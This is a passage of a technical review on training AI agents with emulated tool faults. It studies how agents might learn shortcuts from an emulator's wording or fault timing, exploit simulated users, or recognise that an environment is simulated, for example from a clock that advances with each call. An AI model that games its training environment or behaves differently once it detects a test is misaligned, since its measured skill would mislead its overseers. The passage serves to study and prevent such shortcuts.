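The scenario or the user can reveal that a transcript is simulated, as can the tools. To isolate the environment, Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor re-create 50 real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, each from its first user message. They cut every transcript off before the second user message, so each contained only a genuine request and the agent's work with its tools. Critique refinement raised the win rate on all four models they tested. A second method, which runs the target inside real agent software so that its instructions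 and tool descriptions are genuine, raised it on three. But with either method alone, the win rate stayed below 20 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Because the second method leaves few other differences, the remaining gap probably comes largely from the simulated tool results.

For these experiments, they also wrote a prompt for using a model to detect simulated tool results one at a time. The model is given the conversation so far and the next result, and is told that about half of the results in the pool come from real tools and half from another model. It then gives a score between 0 (certainly simulated) and 1 (certainly real). With another prompt, the model compares two transcripts that start with the same request and judges which agent was working in a real environment. The win rates above come from a more general ranking prompt, so they don't measure how reliably a model can spot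 one simulated result. A trainer could easily adapt the detector by giving it equal numbers of emulated and real errors and checking how often it is right.

Language models decided the win rates, and nobody checked their judgments against human ratings. The gains don't seem to depend on which model judged, since they persisted in coding tests when GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 judged each other's transcripts. But the purpose was realistic evaluation, not training on faults, and most of the tool results were ordinary. The experiments support the claim that current models can often recognise a simulated environment, but they don't show that emulated errors in particular stand out, or that an agent would learn to act on the difference.

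### A message-only baseline

A model can learn a shortcut in diagnosis only if the style of an error predicts the right response. A trainer can test for this with a message-only baseline, adapted from a test in which Gururangan and colleagues classified sentence pairs using only one sentence from each pair. The trainer labels each emulated error with the right response (retry, use another tool or stop), trains a classifier on the error text alone, and compares its accuracy with chance.

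Chance means always giving the most common answer. If 60 percent of the faults call for a retry, a classifier has to beat 60 percent, not 33. All errors from the same task should go together in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the classifier could memorise details of the task. Modarres and colleagues took the same precaution with their prompts. The test set also has to be large enough. With 1,000 errors and a 60 percent baseline, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so a two-point lead could be luck but a ten-point lead could not.

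A good score doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because phrases such as "permission denied" ought to predict the right response. The trainer therefore needs to run the same test on real errors from similar faults, such as the logged ones that Agent-Reflex replays. If chance is 60 percent for both sets, and the classifier scores 75 percent on real errors but 92 percent on emulated ones, then the emulated errors contain more clues to the right response, either in their content or in their style. To separate these explanations, the trainer can replace every phrase that states the cause or gives advice with a neutral placeholder. If the classifier still beats chance on what is left, such as tone, length and layout, then style predicts the right action in training, which is the first half of condition 2 in the definition of a style shortcut.

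Results also depend on the classifier. On the same texts from six models, Suzuki and colleagues reached 49.2 percent with a classifier that only counts words and word fragments and 85 percent with a small language model. If a word-counting classifier fails to beat chance, that therefore doesn't show that emulated errors are indistinguishable from real ones. It is still a good first test because its weights show which phrases set the two apart.

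A variant of the test can detect the difference in authorship. The classifier reads all of the tool's replies, including successful ones, and predicts whether the call really worked. It should do well on loud faults but no better than chance on silent ones, since a false confirmation is supposed to look like a true one. Above-chance accuracy on silent faults points to a flaw in the environment.

Finally, the trainer can test the classifier on errors from a held-out emulator. McGovern and colleagues found that their detectors missed much more machine-written text when it came from an unfamiliar model, but not when it covered an unfamiliar subject. A similar drop in detection here would mean that the cue is specific to one emulator rather than shared by many models.

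### Cues that agents can read but don't use

A message-only classifier learns from the text alone. An agent also has the conversation, its list of tools and the results of earlier attempts, which may be more useful to it than the emulator's style.

Xu and Wu's second experiment shows how much agents' use of wording can vary. They ran tasks from a public benchmark up to a certain tool call, made the call fail, and let the agent continue from that point with different error texts. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, on 24 scenarios for each of seven kinds of failure. The table gives the average percentage of runs in which the agents recovered. The two columns for correct advice differ only in phrasing, and "impossible advice" is advice the agent can't follow, such as running a terminal command.

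| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Correct advice, version 1 | Correct advice, version 2 | Impossible advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 | 82 | 81 |
| Missing field | 86 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| Wrong tool | 80 | 81 | 82 | 81 | 81 |
| Missing resource | 98 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Expired credentials | 61 | 82 | 84 | 84 | 45 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 28 | 53 | 0 |
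| Rate limit | 59 | 5 | 6 | 88 | 8 |

In the first four rows, the mistake was in the agent's own call, and no message changed recovery by more than four points compared with "Operation failed." The agents could see what they had done wrong, so they hardly needed the message.

In the other three rows, the agents relied on the message, and their recovery rates varied greatly with its wording. After a rate limit, agents recovered in 6 percent of runs with "Wait before retrying." and in 88 percent with "Wait a few seconds and call place_order again" and similar messages. The advice is practically the same, and the agent already had the name of the failed call. With expired credentials, adding a terminal command to the message cut GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate from 75 to 6 percent, even though it had a login tool that would have solved the problem.

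Xu and Wu used prepared texts, not an emulator's output, and tested the models without further training. Their results therefore show how agents already read error messages, not what they would learn from emulated ones. But the results suggest that an emulator's style is most likely to matter for outages, expired logins and rate limits, where the agent has little information besides the message. GTM and Fission-GRPO mostly emulate errors in the agent's own calls, where the wording made almost no difference in Xu and Wu's tests.

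## Predictable timing and guaranteed recoverability

An agent could exploit when an emulator's faults occur and how they end, even if the error messages were indistinguishable from real ones. A few lines of code usually decide both, regardless of what writes the message. Most published experiments on such schedules insert faults with code instead of an emulator, but a trainer can apply the same schedules to an emulator.

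### The hazard of a fault

The hazard, *h_t = P(F_t | H_t)*, is the probability of a fault *F_t* on call *t*, given the history *H_t* before that call. An agent that has learned the hazard can decide without reading the error whether to retry.

Suppose the booking agent's payment tool fails on 20 percent of calls. If each call fails independently, the hazard is always 0.2, and at least one of three retries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. Now suppose the failures come in outages, so that a call fails with probability 0.025 after a success and 0.9 after a failure. The tool still fails on 20 percent of calls in the long run, but the probability that at least one of three retries succeeds falls to 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent. An agent that learned to rely on three retries in the first environment would find that all three fail almost three times out of four in the second.

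Four common schedules each reward a simple rule:

| Schedule in training | Hazard | Rule that earns reward | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault always on the first call | 1 on the first call, then 0 | Make the call twice | Faults that last or start later |
| An independent chance *p* on every call | Always *p* | Keep retrying | Outages |
| At most *K* failures in a row | 0 after *K* failures | Retry up to *K* times | Outages longer than *K* calls |
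| Only tasks that stay solvable | Any | Never stop | Every route is down |

Rewording the messages would not reveal these rules, because how a fault ends is part of its cause, not its style. The rules are still shortcuts because they depend on how the faults are injected.

### Faults on the first call

In ToolMaze, the benchmark from *When Tools Fail*, transient faults affect only the first call to a tool, while permanent faults affect every call. If several tools can do the same job, the fault affects only the one the agent tries first. AgentRobustBench also injects its faults on the first call.

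An agent could handle every loud fault in ToolMaze by counting. It would repeat the call once, take another route if that failed, and stop if there was no other route. This would work because a second failure always means that the fault is permanent, and the alternative never fails. Current models don't behave this way. Even when warned that tools may fail, they recovered from 81.44 percent of loud transient faults but only 38.12 percent of loud permanent ones. However, ToolMaze is a test, and these models had not trained on its schedule.

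Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested a rule of this kind by having software send every call twice and show the agent only the second reply. On ToolMaze's silent transient faults, this raised average success for seven open models from 39.9 to 60.4 percent, though the software never examined a reply. When the faults persisted, success rose only from 25.6 to 27.0 percent. Sending every call twice also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average.

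Dip and colleagues' result shows that training on first-call faults would reward an agent for finding this rule. They built the rule by hand, so the result doesn't show that an agent would learn it. A penalty for duplicate payments would make the rule less rewarding.

### Random faults with a cap

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, designed a more careful schedule for training. They point out that if a random fault happens to disappear on the next call, indiscriminate retrying looks like skill. Their injector therefore decides at the start of each attempt whether the task will remain solvable, and how:

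1. It picks one of three scenarios. In S1, it blocks nothing. In S2, it chooses one of several interchangeable tools at random and blocks it, so the agent has to switch. In S3, it blocks every route to completing the task.
2. When the agent calls a blocked tool, the injector always returns a failure.
3. When the agent calls any other tool, the injector leaves the call alone with probability 0.60. It returns one of six loud errors with probability 0.26 and one of three silent corruptions with probability 0.14.
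4. It stops adding random faults after five in one attempt, and never adds more than two in a row on the same tool.

For an unblocked tool, the hazard is therefore 0.40 until the agent reaches one of the limits, and zero after that. After one fault, a retry works 60 percent of the time and a second retry always works.

The cap also lets an agent diagnose a blocked tool by counting consecutive errors, without using their wording. Suppose the injector blocks the payment tool in one attempt out of five. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the tool is blocked is 49 percent after one loud error, 79 percent after two in a row and 100 percent after three, because random faults never produce three in a row.

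Chen and colleagues' reward partly discourages the strategy. It halves the score when the agent makes the same call three times and cancels it at four, so an agent that needs the guaranteed second retry earns at most 0.5 instead of 1. That is still more than the maximum of 0.3 for failing.

The injector also makes retrying safer than it is in reality. Its loud errors always mean that the call did not run, so retrying a payment after one can't charge the customer twice. A real payment service can time out after taking the money, and a retry could then charge the customer again.

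### What training on this schedule achieved

Random and permanent faults lowered success in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on retail customer-service tasks. On 402 held-out tasks with faults, its success rate rose from 20.1 to 26.4 percent, while its success rate without faults stayed at about 64 percent.

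Adding a "Bayesian Tool Memory" to the prompt helped more, raising the untrained model's success rate to 36.9 percent and the trained model's to 40.8 percent. This memory contains advice, a list of fallback tools, and estimates of how often attempts recover from each error. The estimates come from runs with the same injector, so they put its patterns directly into the prompt. In a separate test on the full set of tasks, however, the estimates alone added only 1.7 points, compared with 10.5 for the advice and fallback list. However, the advice includes an instruction to retry at least once before trying anything else, which suits an injector whose random faults clear quickly.

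The held-out tasks were new, but the injector was the one used in training, so better scores could reflect a recovery skill, knowledge of the schedule, or both. Chen and colleagues also varied the limits on faults. The trained model with the memory succeeded on 52.2 percent of tasks with at most one fault in a row and three in total, 43.8 percent with the training limits, and 41.8 percent with at most three in a row and seven in total. An agent that depended on the second retry always working should have done worse in the last condition, but a two-point drop in a single run is within the noise. The test is also weak because three random faults in a row are uncommon even when the limits allow them (0.4³, or 6.4 percent).

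The results for different errors could more easily reflect a shortcut. The injector treats "HTTP 401/403 Forbidden" as a random fault, so a refused login usually succeeds when the agent tries again. Real errors of this kind normally persist until someone changes the credentials or permissions, and in PALADIN's catalogue the agent stops at once after a permission error. With the memory in place, training added 10.2 points on these errors and 12.5 on errors about changed data fields, compared with 5.6 on timeouts. An agent that had learned to resend refused calls would produce this pattern, but so might one that had become more persistent in general. Chen and colleagues treat the differences as purely descriptive. A test in which refused logins stay refused would help distinguish between these explanations.

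### When stopping never pays

If a trainer keeps only tasks that the agent can still complete, some route always works, no matter how many attempts have failed. The agent never sees evidence that it should stop. If both payment services are down, the right response is to tell the user that the room isn't booked, but an agent trained in this environment has only earned reward by carrying on.

S3 adds impossible tasks but doesn't fully solve the problem. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues built on give credit only for completed tasks, and the team added no reward for stopping because such a reward might encourage agents to give up too early. An agent in S3 can earn only partial credit, for the required actions it completes. The penalty for long attempts applies only to completed tasks, so an agent loses no credit if it keeps trying different calls.

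Training also introduces the impossible tasks (S3) late. The first three of its five phases have no such tasks, and 25 percent of the tasks in the last phase are impossible. The share of attempts in which the agent handed the task to a human rose from 23.7 percent before S3 was introduced to 33.3 percent in later phases. Chen and colleagues don't present this increase as evidence that the agent stops correctly, and their final tests leave S3 out.

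Reinforcement learning with GRPO can filter out impossible tasks even when the trainer doesn't. GRPO only compares attempts at the same task, so a task on which every attempt scores zero doesn't change the agent. Rewarding correct reports of failure would create a difference in scores to learn from, provided the scorer can check whether the task was impossible. ToolMaze shows that this check is feasible in a test, since it counts stopping as a recovery when a permanent fault leaves no other route.

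### Random timing and real outages

When faults are injected at random, as in Agent-Reflex, an agent can't tell from a call's position whether it will fail. But if the trainer draws each fault independently, the agent can learn that a call is no more likely to fail after another failure, whereas real failures often cluster.

*Assess and Summarize* (2023) examined outages in 18 Microsoft systems between January 2020 and October 2022. Outages with persistent impact outnumbered those with intermittent impact by about 1.8 to 1, and an outage had 9.36 related incidents on average. The records cover only events serious enough to count as outages, so they can't be used to estimate how likely an ordinary call is to fail. But they suggest that a trainer should sometimes make related tools fail together, whereas in ToolMaze the alternative always works.

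Services also differ, and using one value of *p* for every tool would hide the differences. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured companies that host open language models and found that some kept slow responses below 0.3 percent while others approached 5 percent. The signs a client could use to recognise an error and recover from it varied too.

Some real faults never clear by themselves. Dip and colleagues found that 10 of 15 public research services silently ignored a misnamed search filter and returned the count for the unfiltered search. When they gave agents documentation that misnamed a filter, 89.8 percent of the answers were wrong, and sending every call twice still left 89.5 percent wrong. This kind of fault recurs on every call until the agent changes its request.

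Clustering also makes a run of errors weaker evidence that a tool is blocked. Suppose the payment tool is blocked in one attempt out of five, as in the earlier example, but each retry during a temporary outage fails with probability 0.9. The chance that the tool is blocked is then 49 percent after one loud error, 52 percent after two and 54 percent after three. An agent that had learned from the capped schedule would treat the third error as proof that the tool is blocked. This does little harm if the second payment tool works, but if there is no second tool, the agent gives up on a service that may soon return.

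### A clock that moves with each call

Simulated time can be predictable too. In Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi's *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents assign work to the staff of a simulated company. A judge model examined the reasoning of 350 agents based on open models. Thirty-eight treated the environment as simulated without suspecting that the people or the situation were made up. About 85 percent of the sentences where they did this were about the clock, which advanced with each tool call. One agent worked out that checking for messages took about five seconds, so four minutes would take about 48 checks.

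Thirty of the 38 agents used GLM models, so the habit may not be general. Another 90 agents suspected that someone had constructed the situation, mostly from reasoning about its purpose. None of this concerned tool faults, and Taraz and colleagues didn't train the agents. But a clock like this could distort training on rate limits. If an emulated service requires a one-minute wait and every call takes five simulated seconds, an agent can meet the requirement by making twelve calls. On a real service, twelve quick calls might take a few seconds and keep the limit in force.

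*CoworkerBench* (2026), another simulated workplace, also lets only the agent's calls advance time, so that results don't depend on the speed of the model or the machine. *SCLATE* (2026) uses a compromise, a clock that runs at normal speed while the agent or a tool is active and skips idle periods.

### Memorised Atari games

Researchers who trained agents on Atari games had a similar problem. The games in their standard test environment always started in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could score well by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen.

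*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2018) demonstrated this with the Brute, a program that searches for the best sequence of actions and replays it. The paper then introduced sticky actions, which give the game a 0.25 probability at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's score on Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while the score of DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

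Starting each game from a random state did not stop programs like the Brute from doing well, because everything after the start remained predictable. Similarly, a tool fault that occurs at a random moment but always clears on the next call is still predictable once it begins. A trainer has to vary how faults end as well as when they begin.

Sticky actions occur at random, independently at each step. That suits an Atari game, because the original console has no pattern of stuck controls for the agent to learn. Payment services do fail in patterns, so independent random faults can break up a memorised sequence but don't teach an agent how long to keep trying.

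### Does fixed timing make results comparable?

ToolMaze injects its faults at chosen points because random faults might give one model harder failures than another. *When Tools Fail* gives every model the same fault responses, and *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) triggers each fault once, at a controlled step. Controlling faults this way makes a test fairer, and an agent that doesn't learn during the test can't adapt to the schedule.

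The argument doesn't apply to training, where the agent encounters the schedule thousands of times and the algorithm reinforces any rule that fits it. Fixed timing also doesn't guarantee a fair test if one of the agents trained on the same timing, because that agent encounters the same faults as the others but has already learned how they end.

Even without training, a single fault schedule can favour the wrong method. Dip and colleagues compared sending every call twice with their own method, which checks each reply for inconsistencies. On ToolMaze's one-time silent faults, sending calls twice scored 60.4 percent, compared with 47.6 percent for the consistency checks. On the real services with faulty documentation, sending calls twice left 89.5 percent of answers wrong, while the consistency checks left 21.3 percent wrong.

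Testers can vary the timing of faults and keep results comparable. They can draw many schedules at random in advance, including long outages and faults that never clear, and test every model on the same set. Each schedule specifies what happens on the first, second and third call to every tool. The Atari results suggest that such variation need not obscure real differences between methods. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning, adopted sticky actions by default. Sticky actions usually lowered scores but preserved the qualitative differences between the two methods it compared.

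## Does training on emulated faults teach the shortcut?

The worry about emulated faults rests on an argument with three premises:

1. During training, an artifact of the emulator predicts which action will earn the reward.
2. The agent learns to follow that artifact in place of diagnosing the fault.
3. In deployment, the artifact no longer predicts the right action.

If an emulator's faults contain a useful cue, the agent relies on that cue, and faults in real software lack it, then the recovery rate that a trainer measures with the emulator overstates the agent's recovery rate with real tools. Any of these conditions may fail even if the other two hold.

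### When a phrase beats a status check

Suppose half of the payment tool's faults are transient. The emulator writes "temporarily unavailable" in 95 percent of transient faults and 5 percent of permanent ones. One agent retries when it sees the phrase and otherwise switches to the second payment tool, so it chooses correctly 95 percent of the time in training. Another agent ignores the wording and checks the service's status page. Status pages are sometimes out of date, so this agent chooses correctly 90 percent of the time.

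Suppose real payment services use the phrase in 30 percent of both transient and permanent faults. The agent that follows the phrase retries after 30 percent of transient faults and switches after 70 percent of permanent ones, so it is right only half the time. The agent that checks the status is still right 90 percent of the time.

The phrase's five-point lead in training understates how strongly the reward favours relying on it. Suppose an agent could use both the phrase and the status page, and that their errors are independent. The phrase multiplies the odds of a transient fault by 19 (95/5), while a status page that reports a lasting outage divides them by 9 (90/10). The phrase is the better guide when the two disagree, so checking the status page never changes the best choice. An agent that has learned all it can from this emulator will skip the check, which also saves a call. If the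 phrase were right only 85 percent of the time, the status page would be the better guide whenever they disagreed. The artifact's effect therefore depends on how it compares with the other evidence available, and a faint stylistic habit may do no harm.

Once the agent follows the phrase, GRPO does little to change that behavior. If each of eight attempts at a task has a 95 percent chance of success, all eight succeed in about 66 percent of groups (0.95⁸), and those groups provide no training signal. In the other groups, if no attempt includes a status check, GRPO only reinforces the attempts in which the emulator happened to use its usual wording.

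Partial reliance is harder to notice. An agent that follows the phrase in a fifth of its decisions and checks the status in the rest is right 91 percent of the time in training and 82 percent in deployment. Compared with the agent that always checks, it would look one point better to its trainer but do eight points worse in deployment.

### What the emulator knows about the fault

Those percentages are invented. Classifiers can often tell which model wrote a text, but this doesn't show that a model describes brief and lasting outages differently.

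There is reason to expect training on emulated faults to teach the shortcut, because the wording of an emulated error can reveal whether the fault will last. A server that has just failed usually has no information about when it will recover, but an emulator often does, because the trainer's instruction may specify a brief or permanent outage. A model that has just read "the service is down for good" is unlikely to suggest trying again shortly, unless the prompt tells it to hide the cause. If the instruction only asks for an error, and code decides what happens on the next call, the emulator has no information about recovery to reveal.

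One informal observation supports the idea that faults written by language models are recognisably artificial. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, considered having language models write realistic mistakes into worked solutions to maths problems. In early trials, the models often acknowledged that they were making a mistake, or made mistakes that looked unnatural. Wu and colleagues give no counts, and these were reasoning errors rather than tool faults, but an emulator told to write a false receipt could fail in the same way.

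The first premise is largely false in some training systems. When an agent in the Fission-GRPO system makes a bad call, the right next step is always to correct the call and send it again. The agent never has to choose between retrying, switching and stopping, so the emulator's tone can't predict which is right.

### An agent that learned one simulated user

The best evidence that agents pick up a simulator's habits concerns simulated users. In LOGIGEN, a language model plays the customer, but the tools are Python code running on a SQLite database. Zeng and colleagues suspected that their agents might learn to exploit the simulated customer, and designed an experiment to test this.

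Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen-32B twice by reinforcement learning on a subset of their tasks, without the initial imitation training that their main agents received. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user both times, but at different temperatures. At 0.1, it nearly always picks its likeliest words, while at 1.0 its wording varies more. They tested both agents throughout training on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the user.

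The agent trained at temperature 0.1 earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, its benchmark scores also stayed high. With GPT-4.1 as the user, its scores rose and then fell, dropping sharply on retail tasks after peaking at around 600 to 700 training steps. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 earned lower rewards in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's. Zeng and colleagues present these results as curves and don't state the size of the drop.

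Three simpler explanations don't fit the results. GPT-4.1 may be a harder user to serve, but that can't explain why the same agent scored lower with GPT-4.1 later in training than earlier. A general collapse in training would have lowered the scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 too. Memorising the training tasks would also have lowered the scores with both users, since the benchmark's tasks were new.

Another plausible explanation is that the agent had too little practice with different customers, because a low temperature produces less varied conversations. It could then do badly with an unfamiliar customer without having exploited anything. Zeng and colleagues favour the more specific explanation that the agent learned to phrase its questions so that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave extra hints or favourable replies. The curves alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

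LOGIGEN's reward compares the final database with the correct one, so the agent had to make the right changes rather than fool a judge. If Zeng and colleagues are right, the agent exploited what the simulated user disclosed, not how the user worded it, which is closer to answer leakage than to a style shortcut.

The agent's scores with GPT-4.1 rose for hundreds of steps before they fell, so it seems to have learned a general skill first and lost some of it later. The second premise can therefore hold even if the agent learns the skill before the shortcut. In the booking example, an agent that first learned to check the status page would still have a reason to stop, because following the phrase earns more reward.

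An agent may find less to exploit in a tool emulator than in a simulated user. The user speaks throughout the conversation, while faults affect only some calls. An agent can also ask a user for hints in its own words, while most tool calls have fixed fields. The second difference shrinks if the emulator reads the whole conversation, as Simia's does, because the agent's earlier messages can then influence the tool's replies.

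Another experiment with simulated users had more mixed results. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma model to edit documents and solve maths problems in conversation. Training with a prompted Qwen model as the user lowered the editing score, which measures overlap with the target text, from 32.2 to 26.1, but raised maths accuracy from 82.3 to 89.3 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower editing score to simulated users who accept bad work too readily.

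They then tuned the user simulator on recorded conversations and trained the agent again. Editing rose to 34.6 and maths to 91.5 percent. A much larger Qwen model, not people, had played the recorded users, so the experiment shows the value of a better simulator but not how close it came to human behaviour. It also shows that an unrealistic simulator isn't always harmful, since the one that hurt editing helped with maths.

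### How much a mismatch can cost

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let *δ_i* measure how far the simulator's replies at turn *i* differ in distribution from real ones, *H* be the number of turns, and *R_max* be the largest reward per turn. For an agent with fixed behaviour, the difference between its expected total reward in reality and in simulation satisfies

*|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i) δ_i*, with the sum running from *i* = 0 to *H* − 1.

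Early mismatches count more because they affect every later turn. If the mismatch is the same at each turn, the limit grows with the square of the conversation's length. When only the final result earns a reward, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same reasoning gives a smaller limit that grows in proportion to the length. The proof doesn't require the other party to be a user, so it applies equally to tool emulators.

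In the booking example, the emulator uses the phrase for 95 percent of transient faults and 5 percent of permanent ones, while the real services use it for 30 percent of both. These rates differ by 65 and 25 points, an average of 45. For a reward between 0 and 1, this limit means the mismatch can lower an agent's success on this decision by at most 45 points. The success of the agent that follows the phrase drops by that full amount, from 95 to 50 percent, while that of the agent that checks the status page does not drop at all.

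The emulator's realism therefore determines only how large the loss can be. Reinforcement learning may push an agent towards that maximum, because it reinforces whatever works in simulation.

### Practice on the right errors may not be enough

One might hope to prevent this by making the emulated faults cover everything that real tools return. Wu and colleagues' main experiment suggests that coverage isn't sufficient, though it concerns reasoning errors. They wanted small models to correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku, and prepared the training data as follows:

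1. They left 80 percent of the worked solutions correct.
2. In the other 20 percent, they inserted between one and four wrong steps at random places. Simple rules produced these steps, for instance by changing a digit or leaving out a carry.
3. After each wrong step, they added "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.
4. They trained the model to write the admission and the correction, but not the wrong step itself.

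To test the result, they cut solutions off right after an error and had the trained model continue. Some errors came from the same rules. Others came from a copy of the model trained only on correct solutions, and so represented the model's natural mistakes.

On Sudoku, the trained Qwen model recognised 94 percent of the inserted errors but only 8 percent of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma recognised 83 percent of the inserted errors and 20 percent of the natural ones. Qwen recognised 100 percent of the inserted multiplication errors and 78 percent of the natural ones, but it corrected 99 percent of the inserted errors and only 40 percent of the natural ones. Overall accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five points for every model. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for two of the three models and not at all for Gemma.

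The rules might have missed the errors that models make naturally, so Wu and colleagues checked this for multiplication. They collected 100 solutions with natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 artificial errors for each faulty step. The artificial errors included the exact natural one in 95.3 percent of cases for Qwen, 99 percent for Gemma and 96 percent for Llama. They report this check only for multiplication, so the larger drop on Sudoku could partly reflect errors that the rules missed.

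Coverage measures only whether an error can appear in training, not how often or where it does. The multiplication rules gave the exact natural error a probability above 15 percent in 70 percent of Qwen's cases but only 30 percent of Gemma's. Qwen also kept more of its ability to recognise errors, but with so few models, the link between the two may be a coincidence.

Another possible explanation is where the errors were placed. The rules inserted them at random, often at steps the model could do correctly. The model could notice such an error without checking the arithmetic, because it would have written something else. It can't notice its own mistakes this way, because the wrong step is the one it expected. Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that when Qwen failed to correct a natural error in multiplication, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter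 of the time.

If this is what happened, the result applies only partly to tools. Emulated and real tool faults both come from outside the agent, so the agent never has to catch an error it wrote itself. The models were also small (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning. The lesson about coverage is more general. In the booking example, the emulator and the real services both use "temporarily unavailable", but the shortcut still fails because they use it at different rates.

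### Skills that carried over to a new source

Other experiments count against the third premise, or at least show that changing the source is not always harmful. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find false statements in scientific peer reviews. They used Qwen3-32B to insert unsupported claims into human-written reviews for the training data. A detector could have succeeded by recognising Qwen's style, so they made new test sets with claims inserted by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B.

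The best detector's F1 score on whole reviews fell by at most 2 points with Mistral and rose by up to 1.9 with Llama. Its ability to name the type of error varied more, by up to 6.6 points in either direction. These small shifts suggest the detector didn't depend much on Qwen's particular wording.

These results don't rule out that the detector may have relied on signs of how the errors were made, because Lin and colleagues kept the same catalogue of error types and the same instructions. Every test set contained human-written reviews with some sentences rewritten by a model, so a detector that had learned to recognize any model's writing would pass. An agent could detect tool faults in the same way if a model wrote the failures but not the successful outputs.

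Real errors are a better test. Two experts read 1,161 authentic reviews and found 20 with false claims. The trained detector flagged all 20, but also 22.1 percent of the sound reviews, or about 250. Before training, the same model flagged 19 of the 20 and 29.5 percent of the sound reviews. Training on synthetic errors therefore mainly reduced false alarms, by about 85. With only 20 cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 83 percent.

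The false alarms also suggest that the detector does worse when the source of the reviews changes. Its scores on synthetic reviews from the same conference imply a false-alarm rate of about 13 percent, compared with 22.1 percent on real reviews. The rise may reflect the difference between synthetic and real errors, but it may also reflect differences in the sound reviews. Lin and colleagues built the synthetic set only from reviews that agreed with the paper's final assessment, which probably made it cleaner.

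Fission-GRPO is more directly relevant because it trains agents on error messages from a tool emulator. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues replaced the emulator's messages with a single fixed message, which contained only a notice that the call had failed and an instruction to check its format, function name and parameters. The table gives accuracy on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark for tool use.

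| Agent | Ordinary GRPO | Extra practice, fixed message | Extra practice, emulated messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.12 | 17.75 | 20.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.38 | 37.25 | 40.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.75 | 44.00 | 46.75 |

A fixed message can't contain a stylistic clue to the right answer, so the gain from training with one must come from the extra practice at recovering. This gain makes up between a fifth and a third of the total improvement. The rest came with the emulated messages and carried over to a benchmark that doesn't use Fission-GRPO's emulator. For the largest agent, the rate of recovery after an error rose by an average of 5.7 points over ordinary GRPO, and the rate of success without any error rose by 1.75 points.

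BFCL isn't fully independent of the training data, because Zhang and colleagues modelled their training tools on it. τ-Bench and τ²-Bench use quite different tools. On τ-Bench, the largest agent scored 51.3 percent on retail tasks and 40 percent on airline tasks, compared with 39.1 and 36 percent for ordinary GRPO. It also beat ordinary GRPO on all three parts of τ²-Bench, but another GRPO variant that used no emulated messages beat the agent on two of them, with 39.5 against 36.8 percent on retail tasks and 34 against 32 percent on airline tasks.

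The emulator's messages may have helped by revealing part of the answer, such as the correct value for a parameter, although reviewers judged nearly all of them free of leaks. An agent could learn from such leaks and still do well elsewhere, because it would be learning what a correct call looks like.

These results make it unlikely that Zhang and colleagues' agents learned only the emulator's style. The agents may still have learned some of it, because a real gain in skill can hide a smaller reliance on style. The system also leaves little room for a shortcut, because it deals only with mistakes in the agent's own calls. Outages and rate limits would be a harder test.

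### Scores measured on the trainer's own faults

*PALADIN* reports a much larger gain, and its training does cover outages. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters recovered from 23.75 percent of faults before training and about 90 percent afterwards (89.86 percent in the abstract, 89.68 percent in the results table).

Both figures come from faults that PALADIN's own pipeline produced. A GPT model assigned an error to each test task, and GPT-5 simulated the tools and graded the agent's recovery against guidelines that listed the expected strategies. GPT-5 had also written the recoveries in the training set of more than 50,000 examples. The agent learned to imitate them, so a high score may partly reflect agreement with GPT-5 about what a good recovery looks like.

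The team also used a second benchmark, ToolReflectEval, on which the recovery rate rose from 22.80 to 86.09 percent. Its tasks came from other researchers, but the team ran them in the same simulator. A further test in the same pipeline used errors missing from PALADIN's catalogue. The recovery rates reported for these errors match the main results for all four models after rounding, so it's unclear whether they are a separate measurement.

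Training accounts for only part of the gain. When an error occurs, PALADIN searches a bank of more than 55 example failures for the closest match and supplies the recommended response. Without this lookup, the trained Gemma model recovered from 61.4 percent of faults. A comparison system that chose from a prepared list of recovery actions reached 76.34 percent, so access to suitable recovery actions seems to matter at least as much as training.

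Some of the improvement would probably carry over to real tools. The catalogue draws on developer forums, documentation and engineering blogs, and its advice about standard codes is sensible. An agent that has learned to stop after a permission error should benefit wherever services use that error code correctly. But the rise in recovery to 90 percent was measured inside PALADIN's simulator, and the tests can't show how much of it depends on that simulator.

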